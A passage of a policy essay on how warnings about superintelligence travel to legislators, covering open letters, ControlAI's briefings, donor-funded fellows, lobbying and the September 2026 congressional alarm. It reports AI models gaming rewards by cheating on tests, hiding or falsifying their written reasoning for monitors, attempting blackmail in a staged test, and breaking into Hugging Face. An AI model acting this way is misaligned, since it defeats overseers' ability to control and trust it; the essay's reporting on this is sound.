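Reagan could ask the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff about *WarGames*, and Clinton could call a meeting of scientists. An ordinary legislator who wonders about superintelligence has much less help. García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, reports that British parliamentarians often have only two to five staff, who must cover every subject. Technical claims about AI therefore reach legislators mostly through people with their own reasons for bringing them, and the claims often change in the process.

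### Experts by invitation

In the autumn of 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held a series of private meetings on AI for senators. Malo Bourgon, the head of MIRI, submitted a five-page statement, *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (Bourgon, 2023), for the meeting on "doomsday scenarios". He argued that once researchers automate a task such as chess, machines soon overtake people and stay ahead, and he expected the same to happen with science, persuasion and planning how to gain power. He also argued that developers cannot be sure what goals a trained system will have, a point Yudkowsky and Soares later made in their book.

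Bourgon sounds more certain in his opening summary than in the pages that follow. In the summary, he writes that a loss of control "will result" if developers build smarter-than-human AI with anything like their current understanding, but later he calls it "the likely outcome" unless there are strong global checks. He also writes in the summary that developers will probably be able to build AI that surpasses people at most cognitive tasks "soon", but in the body he calls such forecasts notoriously difficult and adds that present-day systems pose no existential threat. A senator who read only the first page would have missed these qualifications, as well as Bourgon's most alarming sentence, in which he calls human extinction the most likely result of building such AI before anyone has solved the problem of controlling it.

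Bourgon's five pages also included proposals, which Good and Vinge never offered. He wanted a register of advanced AI chips that recorded their location, owner and purpose, and an international alliance to keep such chips in a limited number of monitored data centres. In a footnote he pointed out a possible flaw in President Biden's new executive order on AI, one that officials could fix without having any opinion about extinction. The order required developers to report the results of their safety tests but may not have required them to run any, in which case a company could avoid reporting bad results by not testing.

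### Three open letters

An open letter reaches far more people than a witness statement, but it has to be short enough for all its signatories to accept. Three open letters have mattered most in the debate about superhuman AI.

| Published | Organiser | Request | Some of the signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Future of Life Institute | Pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | Elon Musk, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell |
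| May 2023 | Center for AI Safety | Make the risk of extinction from AI a global priority | Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis, Dario Amodei |
| October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | Prohibit superintelligence until two conditions hold | Hinton, Bengio, Steve Bannon, Prince Harry |

The first letter called for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not pause. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, but no leading laboratory paused.

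The second was the 22-word sentence that von der Leyen and Sunak quoted. It contains no probability, date, mechanism or remedy, so people who put the risk of extinction at 1 per cent can sign it alongside people who put it at 50. This helps explain why the heads of three companies building advanced AI signed the same text as their critics, and why the two political leaders could repeat it without committing themselves to any particular law.

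In October 2025 the signatories asked for a ban on building superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could do it safely and controllably, and strong public support for it. None of the three company heads signed. Baroness Foster told the House of Lords in January 2026 that 800 prominent figures and more than 100,000 other people had signed, according to Hansard (2026), the record of the British Parliament.

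Even a 22-word warning can change in meaning when other people restate it. The signatories of the May 2023 statement wanted reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The headline of *Superintelligent AI*, on the campaign website ControlAI, is "Top experts say AI poses an extinction risk on par with nuclear war". But the signatories did not compare the size of the two risks, just as a city council that makes both floods and fires a priority has not said that they are equally dangerous.

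People also mix up the texts. Lord Clement-Jones had joined a separate appeal for international "red lines" on AI, but when he described it to the Lords, he attributed to it almost exactly the two conditions of the October statement.

### ControlAI's briefings

ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, makes its case to lawmakers one at a time. García Martínez and her colleagues began in the autumn of 2024 with no contacts in the British Parliament. They asked each person they briefed to support a short public statement, whose first sentence paraphrases the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI. They kept the word "extinction" even though the staff and MPs who saw an early version told them that nobody would sign a statement containing it.

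The first ten supporters were the hardest to find, because each risked looking eccentric. Once there were forty or fifty, supporters began to introduce their colleagues. By February 2026 García Martínez had given 140 introductory briefings, 126 of them to parliamentarians in person and the rest to their staff. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, an assessment on a forum for effective altruists, counts 125 supporters by 5 May 2026. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, roughly 6 per cent of its two houses' members, and 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

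The personal meetings seem to have mattered much more than emails from voters. The same assessment, *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, estimates that more than 10,000 emails from ControlAI's British subscribers directly produced only five to ten signatures, or one for every thousand to two thousand emails. ControlAI held just over 160 meetings. The comparison somewhat overstates the meetings' effect, since lawmakers who agree to meet are probably already open to persuasion.

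The group has since expanded abroad. In March 2026 ControlAI (2026) put its total at 279 lawmakers and more than 90 American congressional offices. The newest figures are from Canada. Ishual (2026) reports in *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!* having briefed more than 135 lawmakers there since July 2025. More than 40 Canadian parliamentarians publicly support the group's statement. The campaigners reported all these numbers themselves, though anyone can check the public supporters.

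ControlAI's influence on what lawmakers say is unusually easy to document. Lord Hunt, who opened the January debate on an international moratorium, began by thanking the group "for the support it is giving me", and Baroness Foster thanked it too. It is harder to tell what its supporters agree with. The British statement calls for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems" and says that superintelligence "would compromise national and global security", but it does not call for a ban. Lord Clement-Jones told the Lords that more than 100 parliamentarians backed ControlAI's campaign and then listed a ban on superintelligence among its proposals, so a listener could easily have concluded that all of them wanted one.

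In September 2026, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to support a ban on superintelligence proposed by the MP Alex Sobel (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The group was substantial but smaller than the 93 at Westminster who had signed the milder text by May. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach, although ControlAI had already briefed the prime minister's office.

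Supporters also have other aims. In *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026), Luciana Berger, a member of the Lords who leads the campaign in Parliament, says success would mean both official recognition of superintelligence as a security threat and "serious and significant investment" in Britain's own AI. The second aim may make a government that wants economic growth more willing to accept the first.

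ControlAI also creates opportunities for others to warn officials. It says its work led to a series of hearings on AI risk in the Canadian Parliament, where its staff, Bourgon and two leaders of the Future of Life Institute testified. Members may have taken the witnesses' similar warnings for independent opinions, although ControlAI had helped bring about the hearings and the witnesses already knew one another's arguments.

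### From "some say" to "we expect"

Officials already follow what company heads say, so company heads can reach them without a campaign group. Three speeches by von der Leyen show how a forecast can lose its caveats as it passes from industry to government.

1. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, von der Leyen (2023), in *Remarks of President von der Leyen*, said she did not know how close machines that can reason were: "Some say they will exist in 5 years, some say not."
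2. At the Paris summit in February 2025, von der Leyen, in *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, said that "some expect" models to approach human reasoning within a year. She no longer mentioned anyone who disagreed.
3. In a budget speech that May, which the transatlantic business association EACCNY reprinted, she recalled that "we" had once expected AI to approach human reasoning only around 2050. "Now we expect this to happen already next year."

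The second and third speeches gave nearly the same date but attributed the forecast differently. If three forecasters out of ten expect a breakthrough next year, a speaker can accurately say that some expect it, but needs a reason to believe those three over the other seven before saying "we expect it".

The Commission had relied on statements by Amodei, Altman and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia. Researchers obtained these sources after a lengthy process and described them in an open letter, which the Czech blog post *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025) reprints. Amodei had been less definite in an October 2024 essay, where he wrote that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might also take much longer.

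More than 70 AI scientists signed the letter asking von der Leyen to withdraw the claim, according to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*. They objected that the executives' statements reflected commercial interests, according to CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract “unscientific” AI claims*. Shrishak and Birhane (2025), in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, later put the number of signatories at more than 200. They argue that the same speculation had entered the Commission's plans, including one in which the Commission expects the next generation of models to bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence". They connect this speculation to Europe's aim of tripling its data centre capacity within five to seven years, despite the electricity and water required.

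The missing words probably did not affect the budget. Von der Leyen was arguing that the European Union should commit less of its money years in advance, because nobody can know what it will face. "Some say five years, some say not" would have supported that argument better than a confident forecast did. The mathematical results of 2026 have also supported the forecast. The scientists still had a point about the evidence, since a company head who is raising money would probably have made the same prediction whether or not it would come true.

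Probabilities lose their context in a similar way. Lord Strasburger told the Lords that in a 2022 survey a majority of AI researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. He was almost certainly referring to a survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which the estimates varied with the question. The median was 5 per cent for extremely bad long-term outcomes such as extinction, and 10 per cent for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment because people could not control AI. Only about 17 per cent of the researchers contacted took part. Later in the debate Lord Markham said that "very serious and knowledgeable people" talk about risks of "10% or so", without mentioning the survey, its two questions or its low response rate.

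Strasburger's argument did not need the higher figure, because 5 per cent would still be an enormous risk and, as he observed, aviation would not tolerate even 1 per cent. But anyone who looks up the survey can correct an official who repeats the higher figure, and people may then mistake that correction for a refutation of the concern.

Conditions also get lost when statements are relayed. Hassabis said at Davos in January 2026 that he would support a pause if every other company and country agreed to one. Baroness Foster reported the condition correctly, but introduced it by saying that the heads of leading AI companies "have an appetite" for a prohibition. An executive who expects no such agreement can make the same offer without expecting to have to pause. Lord Hunt wanted the government to "take him at his word", which is probably the most useful response, because only a serious attempt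 at an agreement would show whether Hassabis meant it.

### A scenario reaches the vice-president

Kokotajlo and his co-authors made *AI 2027* public, and JD Vance, the American vice-president, apparently read it. He discussed AI with the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in the interview *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (Douthat, 2025). By most accounts, Vance said that he worried about AI and had read the paper by one of Douthat's recent guests, who was Kokotajlo.

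This meets only the first test of influence, that the official came across the story. Vance reportedly also said he did not know whether America could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, because China might carry on. *AI 2027* supports both concerns, since its plot includes a Chinese theft and a fatal race. A politician who already thinks mainly about China can therefore finish it more worried and still want to go faster. A technical report with a single recommendation would be less open to conflicting interpretations, but a vice-president would also be less likely to read it.

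A year later Vance praised another published warning, Pope Leo's encyclical on the dangers of AI. Inquirer's *Vance hails Pope Leo's AI encyclical as 'profound'* (2026) reports that he welcomed it as a necessary act of moral leadership. His praise is an official mention of the warning, but it doesn't commit the government to anything.

### Fellows on somebody else's payroll

Some technical advisers already work inside government as fellows, specialists who join a congressional office or federal agency for a limited time, often while an outside organisation pays their salary. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets non-profit organisations do this.

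In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in Washington. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, distributes the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It is close to effective altruism, a movement that urges donors to work out where their money does the most good. Some members of the movement consider AI the greatest danger to humanity. According to Lazzaro's (2023) summary of Politico's findings, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, the three senators helping Schumer with AI legislation, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had one of these fellows, as did Richard Blumenthal, whose fellow had come directly from OpenAI. Others worked in the departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security, and for two of the committees that write AI rules.

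Bourgon addressed his statement to Schumer and the same three senators, so his warning went to offices that already had an adviser paid by a donor with similar concerns.

A fellow's technical advice is much harder to trace than a president's speech. It may be a memo, the name of a possible witness or a changed line in a draft. Blumenthal's committee had recently unveiled a plan to license AI developers, the kind of measure Open Philanthropy's critics expected its fellows to promote. But Altman had publicly asked the Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023, so Blumenthal could have heard of the idea without a fellow. Nobody can say whether the fellow influenced the plan without seeing the internal papers.

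Politico's sources saw a conflict of interest and feared that the fellows would turn Congress towards long-term risks and away from rules that would constrain companies now. Open Philanthropy did have a connection to industry, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* notes that it was also an early backer of OpenAI. It was also the first funder of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which trains and places many of the fellows. Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* puts the initial grant at $2.9 million and reports another $11.8 million in 2023 from Good Ventures, the couple's other foundation. Horizon's programme continues, and an advertisement for applicants, *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, mentions a community of more than 85 fellows and alumni.

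Lazzaro called the influence covert, which is only partly fair. Open Philanthropy's public notice, *Technology Policy Fellowship*, invited applications for fully funded places and named congressional offices among the possible hosts. But a voter who read a senator's AI bill had no easy way to learn that a donor had paid one of the senator's advisers. Outside funding is also common in Washington. TechCongress, a separate programme, placed 15 technologists in Congress in 2026, according to its *Where They're Serving*, and congressional offices would have few such specialists without arrangements of this kind.

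In 2026, Young, one of the senators who had hosted a fellow, introduced a bill with Maria Cantwell to require more disclosure. Before temporary fellows could do AI work at a federal agency, they and the agency's head would have to certify that the fellows would not perform functions reserved for government employees. Inspectors would report every year on how many fellows each agency used and who paid them. These rules would not cover the offices of senators and representatives, where Politico had found the fellows who caused most of the controversy.

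### The argument about donors

The fellowships became part of a larger accusation in November 2025, when David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, blamed American distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of rich donors. Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, traces the charge to the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk. She estimates that a few donors, above all Open Philanthropy, have put more than $1 billion into efforts to study or reduce that risk, and calls the result a top-down movement.

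Her estimate, like the warnings, lost a qualification before it reached an official. It covered money to "study or mitigate" a risk, which includes technical research, some of it at AI companies. Sacks described it as propaganda money. To show that it had worked, he cited a poll in which 83 per cent of Chinese respondents but only 39 per cent of Americans thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in too many other ways for that gap to show what the donors achieved. If their campaign had created the distrust, fear of extinction would probably dominate it, but most of the American voters who named AI as a top issue in The Argument's survey did not think extinction likely. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, similarly told Roytburg that people mostly worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not what the billionaires talk about.

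The critics are right that the network is more concentrated than it looks from outside. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reports that Humans First, a campaign aimed at Trump's supporters, grew out of a project by the Center for AI Safety and had early funding from Open Philanthropy. The same centre published the 2023 one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. When a lawmaker hears from a conservative campaign, a fellow and the organiser of an open letter, the same donor may therefore have funded all three.

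But some of the most prominent people giving the warning do not depend on that money for their reputation or living. Hinton had spent a decade at Google and could have retired quietly. Lord Hunt also quoted the British government's own AI Security Institute, which wrote in December 2025 that unintended behaviour could, in the worst case, lead to an irreversible loss of control. Donors can pay to have an argument heard more often, which is a reason to discount the number of organisations that repeat it, but their funding has no bearing on whether the argument is correct.

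Some politicians also suspect foreign funding. In July 2026 the Office of Rep. Gooden (2026) published a letter asking the Justice Department to examine whether groups involved in AI advocacy were properly disclosing funds from hostile governments. The letter does not establish that any group broke the law.

### What each side spends

Companies that oppose strict AI rules have more money and more lobbyists than the people who warn about superintelligence, but the available figures measure different things.

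| Who pays | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft (Lazzaro) | Nearly $69 million in 2022 | All federal lobbying, on AI and everything else |
| Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon (García Martínez) | 299 federal lobbyists in 2024 | The same |
| Technology companies and investors (García Martínez) | Up to $200 million | Two super PACs for the 2026 elections |
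| Donors concerned about existential risk (Roytburg) | More than $1 billion over several years | Research as well as advocacy |
| Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures (Washington Examiner) | $2.9 million, then $11.8 million in 2023 | The Horizon Institute |

Comparing the billion with the $69 million exaggerates the worried donors' wealth relative to the industry's, because the billion covers many years and mostly isn't lobbying, while the $69 million is one year's lobbying by five companies and leaves out their spending on research, advertising and elections. A fairer comparison is between election funds. A super PAC is a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. The largest on the industry's side is Leading the Future, whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as Transformer's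 *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* reports. On the other side, Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards, including rules that Leading the Future is trying to prevent.

Access to officials can matter as much as spending. *Andreessen Horowitz's Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (Birnbaum and Seddiq, 2026) describes the firm, which manages $90 billion and argues for minimal regulation, as a key adviser to White House officials and Republican congressional aides. A firm with that access can answer an official's technical question the same day, while ControlAI has to request a meeting.

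Election spending can also discourage lawmakers from repeating a warning they have already accepted. Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored a state law on AI safety, ran for Congress in 2026. *The Influence Machine*, a newsletter that cites federal filings, reports that an affiliate of Leading the Future spent more than $4.4 million against him. The advertisements did not discuss AI policy. They attacked him over immigration enforcement because he had once worked for the data company Palantir. Members of Congress could see that taking Bores's position might bring similar attacks on them, and according to the newsletter, advisers in Washington were already telling them to avoid it.

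## The United States Congress and the alarm of September 2026

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic prompted dozens of members of Congress to call for urgent action on AI in the second week of September 2026. Coxon left on Tuesday 8 September after four months at the company, gave up his equity, and posted a warning on X. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", according to Solender's *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026). Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of training a model. eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026) quotes his accusation that both companies were "gambling with our lives" in a race to build systems that improve themselves.

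Coxon's central claim was about what AI developers believe, and two of his former colleagues who still worked at Anthropic publicly confirmed it. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment research, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Samuel Marks wrote that developers think their technology could cause extinction, possibly within a few years. The stated timeframe lengthened almost immediately. "By the end of the decade" meant within about four years, but Solender's report opens with warnings that AI could end humanity "in the next decade", which could mean up to ten.

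By Friday 11 September the members of Congress calling for action were mostly Democrats, with a handful of Republicans. One of the Republicans, Anna Paulina Luna of Florida, wanted a special session on AI. On Saturday Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay urging companies to increase their models' capabilities more slowly, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed within hours. On Sunday Hakeem Jeffries, the leader of the House Democrats, said that lawmakers needed to "act urgently" (ABC News, *House Democratic Leader Jeffries calls on lawmakers to 'act urgently' on AI*, 2026). On Monday Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic minority leader, demanded a classified briefing for all senators. Oliphant (2026), in *As Washington freaks out over AI, Trump declares full speed ahead*, thought the strangest sight of the week was Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders, longtime adversaries, together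 urging the government to slow the AI arms race.

### Kill switches, a ban and a committee

Three days after Coxon's post, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, was already promoting a bill he had written with Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican who had raised automated AI research at the 2025 hearing. It is very unlikely that they drafted it in response to Coxon. According to eNCA, the bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. Lieu told CNN that if developers can't do this, people might as well go to an island in the South Pacific and "wait for the apocalypse".

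A kill switch is easy to support because it is useful whether or not one expects extinction. Moran co-wrote the bill but responded to the alarm by saying that "we need AI to flourish" and calling for prudent policymaking. OpenAI could shut down the two models that broke into Hugging Face, but a kill switch would not let a developer stop a model that had copied itself onto computers elsewhere.

In the Senate, John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to introduce his own kill-switch bill on 16 September, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, had a separate safety bill. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that senators expected none of the proposals to advance.

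Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, presented the most far-reaching bill on 23 September. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), it would:

- ban superintelligence, which it defines as AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or is capable of destroying humanity;
- ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, or to modify their own functions;
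- create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence, to which companies would submit plans before developing a model and which would have to approve it before public release;
- pause the development of advanced AI until the department exists and has issued safety rules;
- direct the department to work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence.

Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty that Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* (2026) compares to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

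Because the definition joins its two halves with "or", a program that could only design a virus capable of killing everyone would count as superintelligence, although it would be far worse than people at most tasks. Neither half is easy to test before it is too late, which is presumably why Sanders and Casar added the precursors. Engineers can test for those, but some current models would probably fail those tests. Anthropic's Claude had already tried to blackmail an engineer in a staged test, and a strict regulator could call that a capacity to deceive. The ban might therefore apply to systems that companies were already selling, depending on where the department set the threshold.

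In a 2003 clause, Brad Sherman asked a research programme to consider AI "which exceeds human capacity", whereas Sanders and Casar's bill would imprison people for building it. The bill had little prospect of passing. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, which wants Congress to confront superintelligence, praised the two sponsors but asked for "a more measured approach". *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) reports that progressives also wanted presidential hopefuls to take up the ban, and quotes Sanders saying that candidates "have got to start talking about it now". The bill was thus partly a way to influence the next presidential campaign.

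Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI, which would be separate from the permanent committees. Lieu had privately suggested the same to his party's leaders. AI affects national security, jobs, energy and consumer protection, so no existing committee is responsible for all of it. Some members objected that a new panel would intrude on their committees' jurisdiction, but most of Solender's sources thought the idea had wide support.

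### Nineteen days in the Senate

Senators from both parties were privately negotiating the proposal with the best chance of becoming law. On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that they might introduce it as early as the following week.

Details of the draft soon leaked. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes a "duty of care", a legal obligation on AI developers to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking those steps. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, adds that the government could block unsafe models and that the draft would override state AI laws. Overriding state laws was likely to cause trouble, since Congress had dropped a proposed moratorium on them only the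 year before.

The negotiators had published no text by 15 September. A day later, Everett and Gold (2026) judged in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the window for action before the midterm elections was "essentially shut". By 29 September, the talks had stalled after having momentum nineteen days earlier, and Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that senators might not even introduce a bill before the elections.

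### The calendar and the sceptics

House leaders could easily resist because they set the calendar. When the House returned on Monday 14 September, it had four days of business left before members went home to campaign for the 3 November elections. On 16 September, 107 House Democrats, about half of the party's members, asked the Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, to cancel the recess and hold votes on AI safeguards. *Action, not vacation* (Stan, 2026) reports that Johnson signalled the same day that the recess would go ahead. Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, said her colleagues had proposals ready and "just need the willpower to move them forward".

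Johnson told CNN that if Congress rushed into an emergency session to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China". He wanted members to meet the heads of AI companies instead, and the only related bill he planned for that week was a narrow one on data centres.

President Trump rejected the alarm more bluntly. On 14 September he wrote that AI needed no guardrails other than a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that America already had one. Eight days later, at the United Nations, he condemned what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

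Some Democrats weren't persuaded by Coxon either. The senior Democrat on one House committee told Solender anonymously, "I think he's wrong." The lawmaker had found that people who made such extreme predictions usually undermined their own credibility. The same person supported a select committee, but mainly because it would save their staff from having to learn about AI. Support for the committee is therefore poor evidence of concern about superintelligence.

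Many Democrats also spoke of dealing with AI in 2027, once they had a majority. Waiting would let them write a bill without Johnson, and in the meantime they could blame Republicans for doing nothing. *Democrats' AI Dilemma* (Mesa, 2026) describes a program, which came to light in November, that a member of Jeffries's staff had built largely with Anthropic's Claude to track lawmakers' posts and draft lines for Jeffries. A September memo from the program recommended "hearings/oversight" on AI "rather than a bill". It also suggested that Jeffries avoid repeating Coxon's concerns because of the company's donations to Democrats. Jeffries's office said that he had not known about the program and had never used its material. By the time of his television interview, he was publicly calling for urgent action.

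### "Super Intelligence" by order

Trump made superintelligence an official term while opposing limits on it. At the United Nations, he said that the word "artificial" "makes it sound fake". On 29 September he signed an order to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (The White House, *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence*, 2026). Federal agencies must use the new term, or "SI", in official documents and communications (Compton, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026).

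The order makes official language harder to track, because a researcher who searches federal documents for "superintelligence" will now find memos about chatbots and scheduling software. It also makes arguments harder to follow. A voter who hears that Sanders wants to ban superintelligence, and that the government calls all AI "Super Intelligence", might reasonably conclude that Sanders wants to ban AI.

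On the same day, after a summit at the White House, technology companies signed a separate accord. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice-President Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them. Within a week, Trump had announced a "Super Intelligence Force". *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that Clayton, the director of national intelligence, would lead it and that its members would include Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent.

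Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the Force later gave the developers of the most advanced models until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. They also write that a bill requiring government approval before a model's release would in effect formalise what the administration was already doing. Although the president had said AI needed no guardrails, the administration was therefore exercising more control over new models than Congress had agreed on.

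The alarm of September may have sped this up, but it cannot be the only cause, because the government had already introduced a voluntary security review of advanced models in early August. Trump or a later president could drop such arrangements without asking Congress.

### The midterms and Nvidia

Democrats won both the House and the Senate on 3 November and will take control on 3 January 2027. Mesa writes that the party had relied on scepticism about AI to win. On 18 November the House Democrats nominated Jeffries for speaker by 251 votes to 11.

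The new majority can issue subpoenas, and it began by talking about investigations. ABC News' *Democrats take the House* (2026) quotes the top Democrat on the House Oversight Committee advising the party's targets to "lawyer up." Hendrix and Jackson's *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (2026) collects lawmakers' statements about the technology inquiries they plan. The entries for 22 and 23 November all concern the chip maker Nvidia, which had just reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive. Members of both parties wanted to know whether the company had complied with limits on chip exports to China and what part the government had played in Huang's return.

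Huang testified in both chambers in the first week of December and said he had been unaware of any diversion of Nvidia chips to China. The Senate Banking Committee will question the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, on 17 December. The most prominent AI hearings after the September alarm were about who gets the chips and who broke the rules. This subject suits Congress because it involves a company, a foreign rival, possible offences and witnesses who can answer under oath, whereas a hearing on the singularity would concern machines that do not exist yet.

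On 3 December, Democratic Leader Hakeem Jeffries announced a task force on corruption for the new Congress (*Speaker-Designate Jeffries Statement Announcing House Democratic Task Force*, 2026). The title of an Associated Press article, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), indicates that the party also has wider plans for AI.

### The November report and three bills

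On 24 November a second warning came from inside the companies. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said that many employees no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be released safely, and that these models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. The models had not yet surpassed people in virtually every field. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted companies to stop training new models.

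Mills describes two technical causes. First, developers train models by trial and error, rewarding them for passing tests, and a more capable model gets better at earning the reward by cheating. Second, researchers had relied on reading the reasoning that models write out before they act, but according to her sources, the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version for the people monitoring them. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back even if this put it at a disadvantage.

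The next day four senators called for action, according to Mills (2026) in *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter*. Mark Kelly of Arizona wanted independent examiners inside the companies, and Sanders repeated his call for a pause. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland said Congress must act. Brian Schatz of Hawaii called it "absolutely indefensible" to put the matter off until next year, as many of his fellow Democrats had proposed in September.

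By 4 December Congress had three detailed bills before it. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to have advanced models evaluated, and would let the government block dangerous ones. Unlike the Senate's September draft, none would override stronger state laws. The table is based on the comparison by Hashim and colleagues.

| Bill | Sponsors | Who would test models | Main control |
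|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Federal safety standards, and limits on how fast capabilities grow |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Independent organisations | Approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Independent organisations | Power to block models, without binding federal standards |

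The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three to address Good's argument directly. It would allow the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and to require meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that the centre could in effect ban fully automated AI research, the step on which an intelligence explosion depends. The bill would also have government evaluators test models before companies used them internally. Mills's report makes this provision look more important, because a law that covered only public releases would miss the models that worried her sources most.

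Mills's report probably did not produce these bills. Its publication and the comparison by Hashim and colleagues were only ten days apart, and Beyer, Jacobs and Trahan had been pressing for stronger rules since at least 16 September. The report may have helped the bills get noticed, since it gave senators who wanted action a new reason to demand it, and the sponsors had texts to offer.

### Why an insider's warning worked

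Outsiders had warned Congress about superintelligence for years, but none had drawn a reaction like the one to Coxon. One explanation is that he had much better access to the evidence. Philosophers and campaigners can argue that a machine might escape control, but a researcher at a leading laboratory can also report what the people building it think.

Access can't be the whole explanation. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis had all signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and few people know more about AI development than they do. Daniel Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI before he wrote *AI 2027*. Unlike the company heads, Coxon had nothing obvious to sell. Executives who call their product dangerous also advertise its power, and a sizeable minority of Americans suspect that such warnings are marketing. It is harder to suspect this of Coxon, who gave up his job and his shares. Hubinger and Marks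 made his account more credible by confirming it while their employer was preparing to sell shares to the public.

There are at least three rival explanations for the alarm, beginning with recent AI results. OpenAI had disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face in July, and in the week Coxon resigned it announced a solution to a million-dollar problem in mathematics. International Business Times' report on him, *AI Researcher Warns Humanity Could Be at Risk by 2030* (2026), links to that announcement. If the break-in alone had been enough, the wave of statements should have come in July. The response then was smaller, with House Democrats asking Johnson in August to call the heads of AI companies to testify. But without the break-in, Coxon's warning might have seemed like fantasy. When Jeffries pressed for votes on AI in September, he described what the models had done at Hugging Face.

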